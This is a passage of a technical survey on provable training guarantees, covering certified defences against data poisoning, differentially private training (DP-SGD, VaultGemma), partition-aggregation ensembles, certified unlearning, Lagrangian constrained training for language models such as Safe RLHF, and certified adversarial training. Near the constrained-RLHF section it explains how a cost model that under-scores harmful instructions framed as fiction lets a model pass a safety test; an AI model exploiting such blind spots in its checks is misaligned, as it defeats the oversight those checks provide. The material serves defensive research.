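- On a diabetes dataset of 320 patients, the attacker could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each to keep the training loss high. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling.
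- On 100 points in two interleaved half circles, the attacker could flip labels. The solver proved its attacks optimal only for up to five flips. For six or more it still gave sound guarantees.

The earlier methods for bounding training certified none of the test predictions in these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which a few altered examples make up a large share of the data. Interval methods can handle millions of examples, but they need large batches and few training steps. The exact method has so far handled only a linear model trained on at most a few hundred examples.

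The exact problem's size limits the networks and training runs it can handle. The number of on-or-off variables is roughly the number of relus multiplied by the batch size and the number of steps, plus one for each training example. A network with 200 hidden units that trains for 1,000 steps on batches of 100 would need about 20 million of them. Constraints of this kind also cannot represent the common cross-entropy loss exactly, so the classification experiments used the hinge loss, which consists of straight-line pieces.

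## Training so that no single example can matter much

Proving how altered data could affect an ordinary training run gets harder with every training step, and tight bounds exist only for very small models. A developer can instead change the training algorithm to limit each example's effect. The proof then relies only on that limit, so it holds for networks of any size, but the model usually learns less from its data.

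### Differential privacy

Researchers developed *differential privacy* to publish statistics about sensitive databases without exposing anyone in them. It applies to a randomised algorithm M, which here is the whole training run. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible outcomes,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε·P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

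Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger guarantees. If δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure. S can be any set of final parameters, such as the set of all parameters that make the model give a particular answer, so the inequality also limits how much one example can change the model's behaviour.

Suppose one training text contains a ten-digit phone number, and a model trained without this text would produce the number with probability one in ten billion. With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, adding the text can raise that probability to at most about eight in ten billion. The guarantee is much weaker for likely events. A behaviour that appears in 10% of runs without an example could appear in up to 74% of runs with it.

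### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard method is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It changes the training step as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every example the same chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient g on each example separately and multiply it by min(1, C/‖g‖), so that none is longer than C.
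3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ·C to each entry of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters as usual.

Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Clipping can also change where training ends. In the one-parameter network, a run from w = 0 with C = 0.2 and no noise converges to 0.55 instead of 0.6. At 0.55 the gradient on b is 0.2, and clipping changes the gradient on a from −0.45 to −0.2, so the two cancel.

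Every step uses the data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Simply adding up ε over 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each gives a total of 100, which is useless. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total for n steps with loss ε₀ each:

ε₀·√(2n·ln(1/δ′)) + n·ε₀·(e^ε₀ − 1)

Here δ′ is an extra probability of failure. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the total for the same 10,000 steps is about 5.8. Random batches reduce it further, because any given example is probably absent from a batch. A step with ε = 1 on a random 1% of the data has a loss of ln(1 + 0.01·(e − 1)), or about 0.017, for the whole dataset. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that developers often track the loss in other forms, such as Rényi differential privacy, that give a tighter total.

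### Several examples at once

Changing k examples amounts to k single changes, so with δ = 0 the probability ratio can reach e^(kε). At ε = 2, three changed examples allow a ratio of up to e⁶, about 403. That ratio places no upper limit on the probability of any behaviour whose probability was already above 0.25%.

The additive term grows too. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives it as δ·(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for k examples. With ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the term exceeds 1 at 13 examples, so the formula gives no guarantee for 13 or more. A calculation based on the actual noise may give a better bound.

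The same paper uses group privacy to certify predictions against data poisoning, based on each class's score averaged over the randomness of training. With δ = 0, changing k examples can at most divide the top class's average score by e^(kε) and multiply the runner-up's by the same factor. The top class therefore stays ahead if its average score is more than e^(2kε) times the runner-up's. At ε = 2, the required ratio is about 55 for one changed example and about 3,000 for two, so the guarantee covers average scores of 99% and 1% against one change but not two.

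### VaultGemma and other private language models

When Google released the one-billion-parameter VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the beginning. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

A long document or one person's data can fill several sequences. The training data can also include the same document up to seven times, with each repeated sequence counted separately. For a text that appears in seven sequences, the ratio e^(kε) is about 1.2 million. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally provide facts that occur in many. They recommend protecting all of a user's data together when it is clear which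 data belongs to whom.

Training took 100,000 steps with batches of about 518,000 sequences and σ = 0.614. Large batches matter because the noise affects every parameter. Across a billion parameters, the noise has a total length of about 19,400·C, while the clipped gradients can add up to at most 518,000·C. With a batch of 1,000, the same noise would be about 19 times as long as the largest possible sum. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models the trade-off between computation, privacy and performance. According to Sinha and McKenna, a key finding is that private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training.

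The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of two models trained without privacy.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

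Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older training recipe.

The benefit shows up in tests of memorisation. Google's researchers gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even allowing for small differences, but found some in every non-private Gemma model they tested.

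*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, published in November 2026, still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. Larger private training runs are technically possible. In *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2023) report training all the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter GPT model with private gradients. Their method distributes the computation efficiently without changing the mathematics of DP-SGD.

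Developers can also limit DP-SGD to fine-tuning an existing model, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI that were newer than its original training data. An automated checker rated 37.7% of the model's claims about those subjects as correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it seems to have learned nothing useful about these subjects. The checker is imperfect, but human raters also found more unsupported claims at ε = 16 than after ordinary fine-tuning.

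Learning from human preferences appears even harder. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) applied DP-SGD to preference training of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, which made training take six times as long. At ε = 16, the trained model ranked the preferred response higher in 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% without privacy and 50% for random guessing.

### Fitting the noise to the data

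DP-SGD adds enough noise for the worst possible dataset, even if no example in the actual data has much effect. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, instead set the noise using the parameter intervals of Abstract Gradient Training, the interval method from the previous section. Their algorithm, Abstract Gradient Sampling, has four steps:

1. Train for a while with clipped gradients but no noise.
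2. For several values of k, compute intervals containing all the parameters that training could have reached if k examples had been different.
3. Use these intervals to find A(k), an upper bound on how far one further change could move the parameters. The largest value of e^(−βk)·A(k) bounds the *smooth sensitivity*.
4. Add noise in proportion to this bound. Training can then continue from the noisy parameters, with the intervals reset to zero width.

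If the noise were fitted only to the actual dataset, its amount could reveal whether an example was present. Smooth sensitivity therefore also takes more distant datasets into account, and β limits how quickly the noise level can change from one dataset to the next.

Tighter parameter bounds therefore allow less noise. In one experiment, Ghitu and Wicker added the noise to a linear model's predictions rather than its parameters. Replacing plain intervals with an exact optimisation every 16 steps reduced the sensitivity bound from about 0.25 to 0.015 and made the private predictions four to six times as accurate.

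Abstract Gradient Sampling has had modest results in private training. The main tests used linear classifiers that took eight numbers per input, and the classifier for a task with five handwritten digits had 45 parameters. On this task, under pure privacy, Abstract Gradient Sampling beat DP-SGD at ε = 5 and above when both used the same settings and DP-SGD's privacy losses were simply added up. But a version of DP-SGD with tuned settings and better privacy accounting outperformed it in every setup, and matched non-private accuracy at ε = 1.

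The method repeats the interval computation for every value of k, which increases the total computation about tenfold. The noise also grows with the number of parameters released. Ghitu and Wicker therefore recommend the method for small models or for a small trainable part of a larger one.

### Training many models and letting them vote

Partition aggregation limits the effect of any single example without adding noise. The method, described in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), divides the training data into k disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each and returns the answer with the most votes. Adding or removing an example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

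One change to the training set must not move other examples to different parts. A hash function therefore assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, so that each model depends only on which examples its part contains.

Suppose 50 models vote 30 to 20. Each vote that moves from the leader to the runner-up reduces the gap by two, so five such changes produce a tie. Ties go to the class with the smaller index. The answer is therefore guaranteed to survive five insertions or deletions if the leader wins ties, and four if the runner-up does. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. In either case, the answer is guaranteed against two altered examples but not against three.

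This is a deterministic every-outcome guarantee that holds for any deterministic training procedure. On handwritten digits, the method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions of training examples. It certified at least half against nine such changes on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and against 20 on German traffic signs, which have 43 classes.

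If an attacker can change only labels, each model can safely train on all the images but use only the labels in its own part of the data. With this variant, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the digits against over 600 label flips, or 1% of the training labels, and kept more than 93% accuracy on clean data. An earlier method could not certify most digits correctly against 200 flips. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the images against over 300 flips.

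Splitting the training data into more parts produces more voting models, but each model then learns from less data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) eases this trade-off by using each example to train several models, in a fixed pattern that still limits how many votes the example can affect. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes another option, bagging, which trains models on random samples of the data and gives probabilistic bounds.

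Partition aggregation may have little room for improvement beyond better base models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if its conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness. A developer still needs the computing power to train all k models and run every one of them for each answer.

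### Removing data after training

*Machine unlearning* aims to remove the influence of certain examples from a model already trained on them. Exact unlearning must give the same result as retraining without those examples. This takes less computation if the model is partitioned, because only the affected parts need retraining.

Certified unlearning usually requires only a statistical version of this goal. For any set of possible parameters, the probability that unlearning produces parameters in that set and the probability that retraining does must each be at most e^ε times the other, plus δ. A differentially private model meets this requirement without further work, but Sosnin and colleagues note that it often loses too much performance.

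One common approach takes a Newton step, which subtracts from the parameters the gradient on the remaining data divided by the curvature of the loss. To remove the influence of b from the one-parameter network at w = 0.6, the step uses the gradient on a, which is −0.4, and the curvature, which is 1. This moves w to 1, exactly where retraining on a alone would end.

For other losses, the step leaves an error. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this error is at most 2MR²/K if the loss has curvature of at least K everywhere. M bounds how quickly the curvature changes, and R bounds the length of the parameter vector. The small example has M = 0, so its error is zero. The paper also proves a looser bound for non-convex losses.

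Noise then has to hide the remaining error. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise in each parameter must be nearly ten times the error bound, so a loose bound can require enough noise to ruin the model.

Other theorems for non-convex networks avoid computing the curvature. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) returns to an earlier point in training, continues on the remaining data using only gradients, and adds noise. It proves an (ε, δ) guarantee for this procedure. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) argues that earlier non-convex methods need a known limit on how fast the gradient can change to set the noise, a requirement that in effect excludes modern networks. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), some newer methods avoid this requirement by fine-tuning with noise and modified gradients.

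A bound on the distance between two models' parameters does not determine how similarly the models behave. If w differs by 0.01, the outputs of f(x) = w·x differ by 10 at x = 1,000, and a tiny difference can change the label a classifier gives to an input near a decision boundary. Conversely, the network f(x) = u·v·x gives the same outputs with u = 0.6 and v = 1 as with u = 1 and v = 0.6. Sosnin and colleagues consider the focus on parameter distance the most critical weakness of current unlearning certificates.

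Adding enough noise gives a guarantee about behaviour, because the inequality then limits the probability of every answer. But the guarantee compares probabilities across many runs, so one particular unlearned model may still answer differently from one particular retrained model.

### When most of the data teaches the wrong thing

All of these guarantees compare a model with the one that slightly different data would have produced, and that other model may also behave badly. If common mislabelled examples cause all 50 models in an ensemble to give the same wrong answer, partition aggregation certifies that answer against at least 24 insertions or deletions of training examples. Differential privacy likewise allows a model to learn a harmful pattern that appears in thousands of sequences. Unlearning a few of those sequences may not help, because retraining on the rest could produce the same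 behaviour.

Limiting the effect of each example can also make widespread errors harder to correct. Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model did not learn a fact at all unless it appeared several times in the training data. If only one text contradicts a widespread error, private training limits that text's effect as strictly as it would limit an attack.

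## Constraints on behaviour as part of the training objective

Limiting each example's effect does not correct an error that most of the data shares. A developer who can state the required behaviour can instead include it in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A fixed penalty increases the loss when the network violates the requirement, while a Lagrange multiplier keeps increasing the penalty until the violation disappears.

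### A penalty and a multiplier on one parameter

Suppose the one-parameter network f(x) = w·x must give at least 0.8 for the input 1, so w must be at least 0.8. Ordinary training ends at w = 0.6. A common penalty adds (μ/2)·(0.8 − w)² to the average loss whenever w is below 0.8, where μ sets its strength. Training then settles where the pull of the data balances the pull of the penalty:

2.5w − 1.5 = μ·(0.8 − w), which gives w = (0.8μ + 1.5)/(μ + 2.5)

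For μ = 1, 10 and 100, w is 0.657, 0.76 and 0.795. It never reaches 0.8, because the slope of the penalty is zero there while the data still pulls w down. A large μ also increases the curvature of the loss. With μ = 100, the curvature below 0.8 is 102.5, so training converges only if the learning rate is below about 0.0195, roughly a tenth of the 0.2 used so far.

The alternative is to minimise the *Lagrangian*, which adds the violation itself, multiplied by a weight λ:

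L(w, λ) = average loss + λ·(0.8 − w)

For a fixed λ the minimum is at w = 0.6 + 0.4λ, so λ = 0.5 gives exactly 0.8. Nobody has to know this value beforehand, because training can find it by alternating two updates:

1. Change the multiplier in proportion to the violation: λ → max(0, λ + α·(0.8 − w)).
2. Take a training step on the Lagrangian with the new λ: w → w − η·(2.5w − 1.5 − λ).

Starting from w = 0.6 and λ = 0, with η = 0.2 and α = 0.5, w moves to 0.62, then 0.648, then 0.677. After ten rounds, w is 0.787 and λ is 0.482. Since λ keeps rising as long as w is below 0.8, they can settle only at w = 0.8 and λ = 0.5. The step size α affects how fast they settle but not where, unless it is so large that they never settle. This procedure is called *primal-dual training*, after the standard names for w (the primal variable) and λ (the dual variable).

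The final multiplier λ shows how much a slightly stricter requirement would raise the loss. The average loss at w = 0.8 is 0.1, twice its unconstrained minimum, and raising the required output from 0.8 to 0.81 would add about λ·0.01 = 0.005. Multipliers also show when requirements conflict. If the output for the input 2 must also be at most 1.2, w can be at most 0.6, so no w meets both requirements. The run then settles at w = 0.64, which violates both, and the two multipliers grow forever.

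### Whether to prefer constraints

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that developers should treat non-negotiable requirements as constraints. It opposes the fixed weighted sum, which amounts to choosing λ by hand and never changing it. In the one-parameter network, a weight of 0.4 gives w = 0.76, which violates the requirement, and a weight of 0.6 gives w = 0.84, which exceeds the requirement and raises the loss unnecessarily.

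Sometimes no weight works. One of their examples is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57) while keeping sin x no higher than a limit such as 0.5. The best answer is x = 0.524, where sin x is 0.5 and cos x is 0.866. The weighted sum cos x + c·sin x is concave on this range, so its minimum is always at one end. That end is x = 1.57 if c is below 1, where sin x is twice the limit, and x = 0 if c is above 1, where cos x is largest.

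Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 reached the target. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good weight, but each attempt requires a full training run, and the multiplier added only about 5% to the time of one run.

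Another argument against fixed weights is that they weaken accountability. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that a stated limit has changed from 0.8 to 0.7. This seems a better argument for publishing the limit than for any particular algorithm, because a developer who trains with a penalty can still publish the limit and check the finished model against it.

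Penalties suit preferences that have no natural threshold, fit into existing training programs, and often work well enough with moderate tuning. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge these advantages and exempt penalties on violations, such as the quadratic one above, from their critique. Adding c·max(0, 0.8 − w) to the loss works even better than the quadratic penalty. It gives exactly w = 0.8 for every c of at least 0.5, because its slope does not shrink as w approaches the limit. In the cosine example, a penalty of the same shape gives the right answer once c exceeds about 1.73. The developer still has to guess how large c must be, but any sufficiently large value works.

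### Oscillation and the last model of the run

For neural networks, the loss is not a convex function of the parameters, so multipliers can fail to settle. In the cosine example, suppose each round minimises the Lagrangian completely before updating λ. While λ is below 1, x stays at 1.57 and violates the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, x jumps to 0, which is well within the limit, and λ falls again. The run alternates between 1.57 and 0 forever and never reaches 0.524.

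Over a long run, sin x does average 0.5, so *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) proposes a randomised solution, which keeps several models and picks one at random for each use. In the cosine example, an even mixture of the two ends meets the limit on average and lowers the average of cos x to 0.5, compared with 0.866 for the best single answer. The difference of 0.366 is the *duality gap*, which is zero for well-behaved convex problems. However, half of the answers come from a model whose sin x is twice the limit, and the developer has to store and run several models instead of one.

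Real networks show the same oscillation. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. The constraints required predictions to stay nearly the same, on average, if a person's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations shown. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would therefore probably have produced a model that violated a constraint, though the last model's violations were close to those of the randomised one.

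The *augmented Lagrangian* reduces the oscillation by combining a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. The penalty makes the loss curve upwards around the limit, and the multiplier removes the shortfall that a penalty alone would leave. In the cosine example with the ideal multiplier of 0.577, x = 0.524 becomes the lowest point of the whole range once the penalty strength exceeds about 4.62. *AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) tested the method on COMPAS and found that the multipliers moved much more smoothly. Switching a person's gender changed 1.5% of predictions, down from 7.6%.

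### From the sample to the distribution

A constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data from the same source. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, proved how many examples are enough to limit this failure. Their first theorem assumes that the losses are bounded and that the class of models has a finite VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. Suppose the developer draws at least

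C·(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples for the objective and for each constraint, where C is an unspecified constant, and finds the best model that meets every constraint on those examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, that model's average loss is at most ε above that of the best model that truly complies. It exceeds each constraint on an average by at most ε. If a constraint applies to every example separately, the model satisfies it on all but a fraction ε of new examples.

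Ordinary learning needs a number of examples of the same order, so in this sense constraints make learning no harder. The number can still be large, about ten million when d = 1,000, ε = δ = 0.01 and C = 1.

This theorem says nothing about how to find the best compliant model, which is the hard part for a neural network. The second theorem by Chamon and Ribeiro therefore concerns the multipliers. It assumes that the losses are bounded and convex as functions of the model's output (though not of its parameters) and that they change at a limited rate M. The objective must be strongly convex. The network must be able to approximate every function in some convex class to within ν, and some setting of the parameters must satisfy the constraints with room to spare. Solving the problem through its multipliers then gives the same kind of guarantee, but the loss can be higher by a further

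(1 + sum of the multipliers)·M·ν

More data does not reduce this term, but a richer network does. Strict requirements increase it, because their multipliers are larger.

A third theorem covers the alternating algorithm, assuming that each round brings the Lagrangian close to its global minimum. It bounds the final value of the Lagrangian, which is weaker than bounding the violation. In the cosine example at λ = 1, both ends of the range give the Lagrangian a value of 0.5, although only one satisfies the constraint. Developers rarely minimise fully in each round. Chamon and Ribeiro updated the multipliers after each pass through the data, and note that the theorem does not cover this.

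Later theorems strengthen the conclusion about compliance. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) proves that at the best multipliers, at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian is approximately compliant and near-optimal, but training might find a different one. For constraints on averages, Elenter and colleagues prove that every minimiser has constraint values close to those of an ideal solution. They also assume that the losses are smooth and that the constraints are not redundant at that solution. With everything else fixed, their bound on the difference shrinks only with the square root of ν, so reducing the bound tenfold requires a hundredfold better approximation. In their COMPAS experiment, giving the model more capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

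*AL-CoLe* removes the approximation term. Under mild continuity and boundedness conditions, the augmented Lagrangian has no duality gap even when the problem is not convex. If the multipliers and the penalty strength approach their best values, and successive rounds come ever closer to the global minimum, the successive models approach compliance with the constraints on the training data. The developer can then keep the last model instead of a random mixture of models. Under stronger assumptions about the solution, and with enough data for sample averages to be accurate for all models at once, any constraint violation on new data is at most the error of those averages.

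All of these results on multipliers depend on finding near-global minima. The theorems in "What is proved about gradient descent over a whole run" establish this only for special networks and a fixed loss, whereas here the loss changes whenever a multiplier does. The results therefore do not yet guarantee that an actual run will succeed.

### Averages and individual examples

A model can satisfy a constraint on average while seriously violating it in some responses. Suppose a harm score must average at most 0. If 95% of a model's responses score −1 and 5% score +10, the average is −0.45, which meets the constraint. With several constraints, each can hold on average even if no single group of inputs satisfies them all.

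Primal-dual training can constrain every example by giving each one its own multiplier, which rises while the model violates the requirement on that example. Training thus concentrates on the examples where the requirement is hardest to meet. Chamon and Ribeiro used this method to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without constraints, about 8% of the test predictions would have changed if the person's gender had been different. With a constraint on each example, less than 1% would have changed.

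*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficulty with such constraints. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which should be as close to 1 as possible but must not exceed x for any input x between 0 and 1. The best value that complies everywhere is θ = 0, but training on a sample gives the smallest x in the sample. If the inputs are spread evenly, this value approaches 0 quickly as the sample grows. But if the probability of an input below x falls like e^(−1/x), a million examples still give θ of about 0.07, and a billion give about 0.05. The model complies on almost all new inputs, as the 2020 theorem requires, yet θ remains well above 0.

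Progress is slow here because the multiplier is unbounded. The multiplier measures how much a requirement on some inputs affects the best achievable loss, relative to how often those inputs occur. *Everywhere Learning* proves a rate of convergence for the dual problem if the multipliers have a finite upper limit. Developers can cap the multipliers, but this relaxes the requirement on the few examples where meeting it would raise the loss most. Capping a multiplier at γ is equivalent to adding a fixed penalty of γ per unit of violation. In the one-parameter network, a cap of 0.4 would leave w at 0.76.

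In the paper's main experiment, a classifier predicted whether a group of cooperating AI agents would solve a programming task. The tasks came from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval. Compared with ordinary training, training with capped multipliers improved accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0%. On MBPP, accuracy fell by only 0.7%, but loss rose by 41.1%. The constraints reduced the largest errors but made the classifier less confident in answers it already had right. This trade-off makes sense if rare large errors are the main concern.

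Even a constraint on every example covers only inputs that the data source produces. Attackers can construct other inputs, and guarding against these requires bounds that hold over regions (see "Enforcing behaviour over whole regions of inputs"). Some requirements can instead be built into the network's structure, so that no choice of parameters can violate them (see "Networks that cannot violate a constraint").

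### Constrained language models

The best-known application to language models is *Safe RLHF* (2023). Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model. *Safe RLHF* adds a second learned network, the cost model, to score how harmful a response is. For a prompt x and a response y, the aim is to

maximise the average of reward(x, y), subject to the average of cost(x, y) being at most d

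The algorithm alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, and estimates the current cost from a moving average of recent scores. Another term keeps the model close to its original version. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports applying the algorithm to Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. After training, its responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers received lower cost scores, but a cost model again assigned those scores.

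Later methods try to avoid the unstable search for the multiplier λ. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) considers all possible ways of assigning probabilities to responses, not only those a particular network can represent. If one of them satisfies the constraints with some margin, there is no duality gap, so the method can find the best multiplier first and then solve an ordinary training problem with it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged. It estimates the multiplier on a small calibration set and uses it to score several finished responses and choose among them. The paper describes using the same score to guide the choice of each token as a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

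*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal probabilities. It instead modifies both updates to damp the oscillation, and proves convergence for the last model of the run. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts direct preference optimization and bounds the constraint violation of its output. This approach needs two trained models, whereas *Safe RLHF* needs three. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to using a fixed penalty.

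Noise is also a problem because the program has to estimate violations from small batches. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an algorithm that shortens a model's reasoning while keeping its accuracy within ε of the original model's. In each step, the algorithm uses a batch of prompts to decide whether to raise or lower the multiplier λ. With 64 prompts and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of five percentage points, so λ could easily move in the wrong direction.

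The effect of multipliers is clearest when the requirements are simple and measurable. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) required language models to use the right format in 99% of their answers and to give valid integers in 99%. It also required 75% of answers to be correct for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 90% for one with 3 billion and 95% for one with 7 billion. All of the models met their thresholds on the training set, and performance shifted slightly in the reported results. The correctness thresholds differed because a model cannot meet a requirement beyond its ability. The experiment shows that training can make a model meet a standard it is capable of meeting, but a safety requirement may not allow a lower threshold for a less capable model.

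*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) shows the effect of tightening a limit on the average number of questions a coding model could ask the user per task.

| Allowed questions per task | Result over 80 training iterations |
|---|---|
| More than 1 | The multiplier stayed at 0, so the limit had no effect |
| 1 | The multiplier was positive only at times |
| 0.5 or 0.75 | The multiplier rose early and settled at a positive value |
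| 0.25 | The single trained model exceeded the limit at test time |
| 0 | Training never met the limit |

A model could satisfy the strictest limit by asking nothing, but training still failed to meet it. So even when a compliant model exists, a training run of practical length may not find one.

According to *Every Sample Counts* (2026), most constrained methods for language models limit only averages across examples. Its own method applies the augmented Lagrangian to each training example and learns where to relax the requirement. The paper reports fewer extreme violations, but this measured improvement does not prove that none remain.

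*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) offers a stronger statistical guarantee on a model's average cost. The method first trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit. The model must then pass a separate safety test, which uses an upper confidence bound on its cost. The paper proves that the probability of returning an unsafe model is at most a value the user chooses, and applies the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

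"Unsafe" in that theorem means that the average score from the cost model is too high. If the cost model wrongly gives low scores to dangerous instructions presented as fiction, they do not count as violations and do not raise λ. If the reward model also rates them as helpful, training makes them more common, and the model can still pass the safety test.

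## Enforcing behaviour over whole regions of inputs

*Certified training* guards against inputs that an attacker constructs, for instance by slightly changing every pixel of a photograph. It computes the loss over a whole region around each training example, not just at the example itself.

### Training on the worst case

The region usually contains every input whose entries each differ from the example's by at most ε. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the standard choices are ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, which let each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, move by up to two or eight. The basic method uses interval bound propagation at every training step:

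1. Form the intervals [x − ε, x + ε] around the training input x.
2. Propagate them through the network to get a lowest and a highest possible score for each class.
3. For each wrong class i, let dᵢ be the lowest score of the correct class minus the highest score of class i.
4. Compute the loss log(1 + Σ exp(−dᵢ)), which is the usual cross-entropy loss with the worst-case differences in place of the actual ones.
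5. Take a training step on this loss.

If every dᵢ is positive, the calculation proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the region. Training usually starts with ε = 0 and raises it gradually to the target.

The loss also penalises networks that are already safe if the intervals are too loose to confirm it. For example, let f(x) = a·relu(x + 1) − b·relu(x) for x between 0 and 1. With a = b = 1, this is the earlier network, whose constant output of 1 the interval method widens to [0, 2]. If the specification requires an output of at least 0.5, the loss max(0, 0.5 − (a − b)) is 0.5, because the lowest output the intervals allow is a − b = 0. One gradient step with η = 0.25 changes the weights to a = 1.25 and b = 0.75, which reduces the loss to zero. The output now rises from 1.25 at x = 0 to 1.75 at x = 1. If the correct output was 1 everywhere, this step introduced errors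 into a perfect model so that the intervals could verify it.

In a full network, every layer multiplies the interval widths by the absolute values of its weights. Certified training therefore favours small weights and avoids units that cancel each other, which limits what the network can represent. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on a seven-layer image network. With ordinary training, the network classified 91.27% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Interval training lowered this to 67.49% at ε = 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255.

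### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Tighter bounds should reduce these needless penalties, but the results are mixed. CROWN-IBP replaces the intervals for the final scores with linear bounds. In CTBENCH it certified slightly more images than plain intervals at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but fewer at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%). Mao and colleagues note that tighter methods often train worse. Earlier papers attribute this to a loss that is less smooth and sometimes discontinuous.

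A single relu can produce such a jump. A common version of CROWN bounds relu(z) from below by the line z if the upper end of z's interval is further from zero than the lower end, and by the line 0 otherwise. When the interval shifts from [−1, 1.01] to [−1.01, 1], the lower bound on relu(z) jumps from −1 to 0. A gradient calculated on one side of the jump does not reflect it. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

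Interval bounds also tighten during training. In the example above, the gap between the interval bound and the true minimum equals b, so it shrank from 1 to 0.75 in one step.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

*Adversarial training* minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss over the region. At each step, an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), searches the region for an input with a high loss, and the network is trained on that input. The true worst-case loss lies between the loss at that input and the interval loss.

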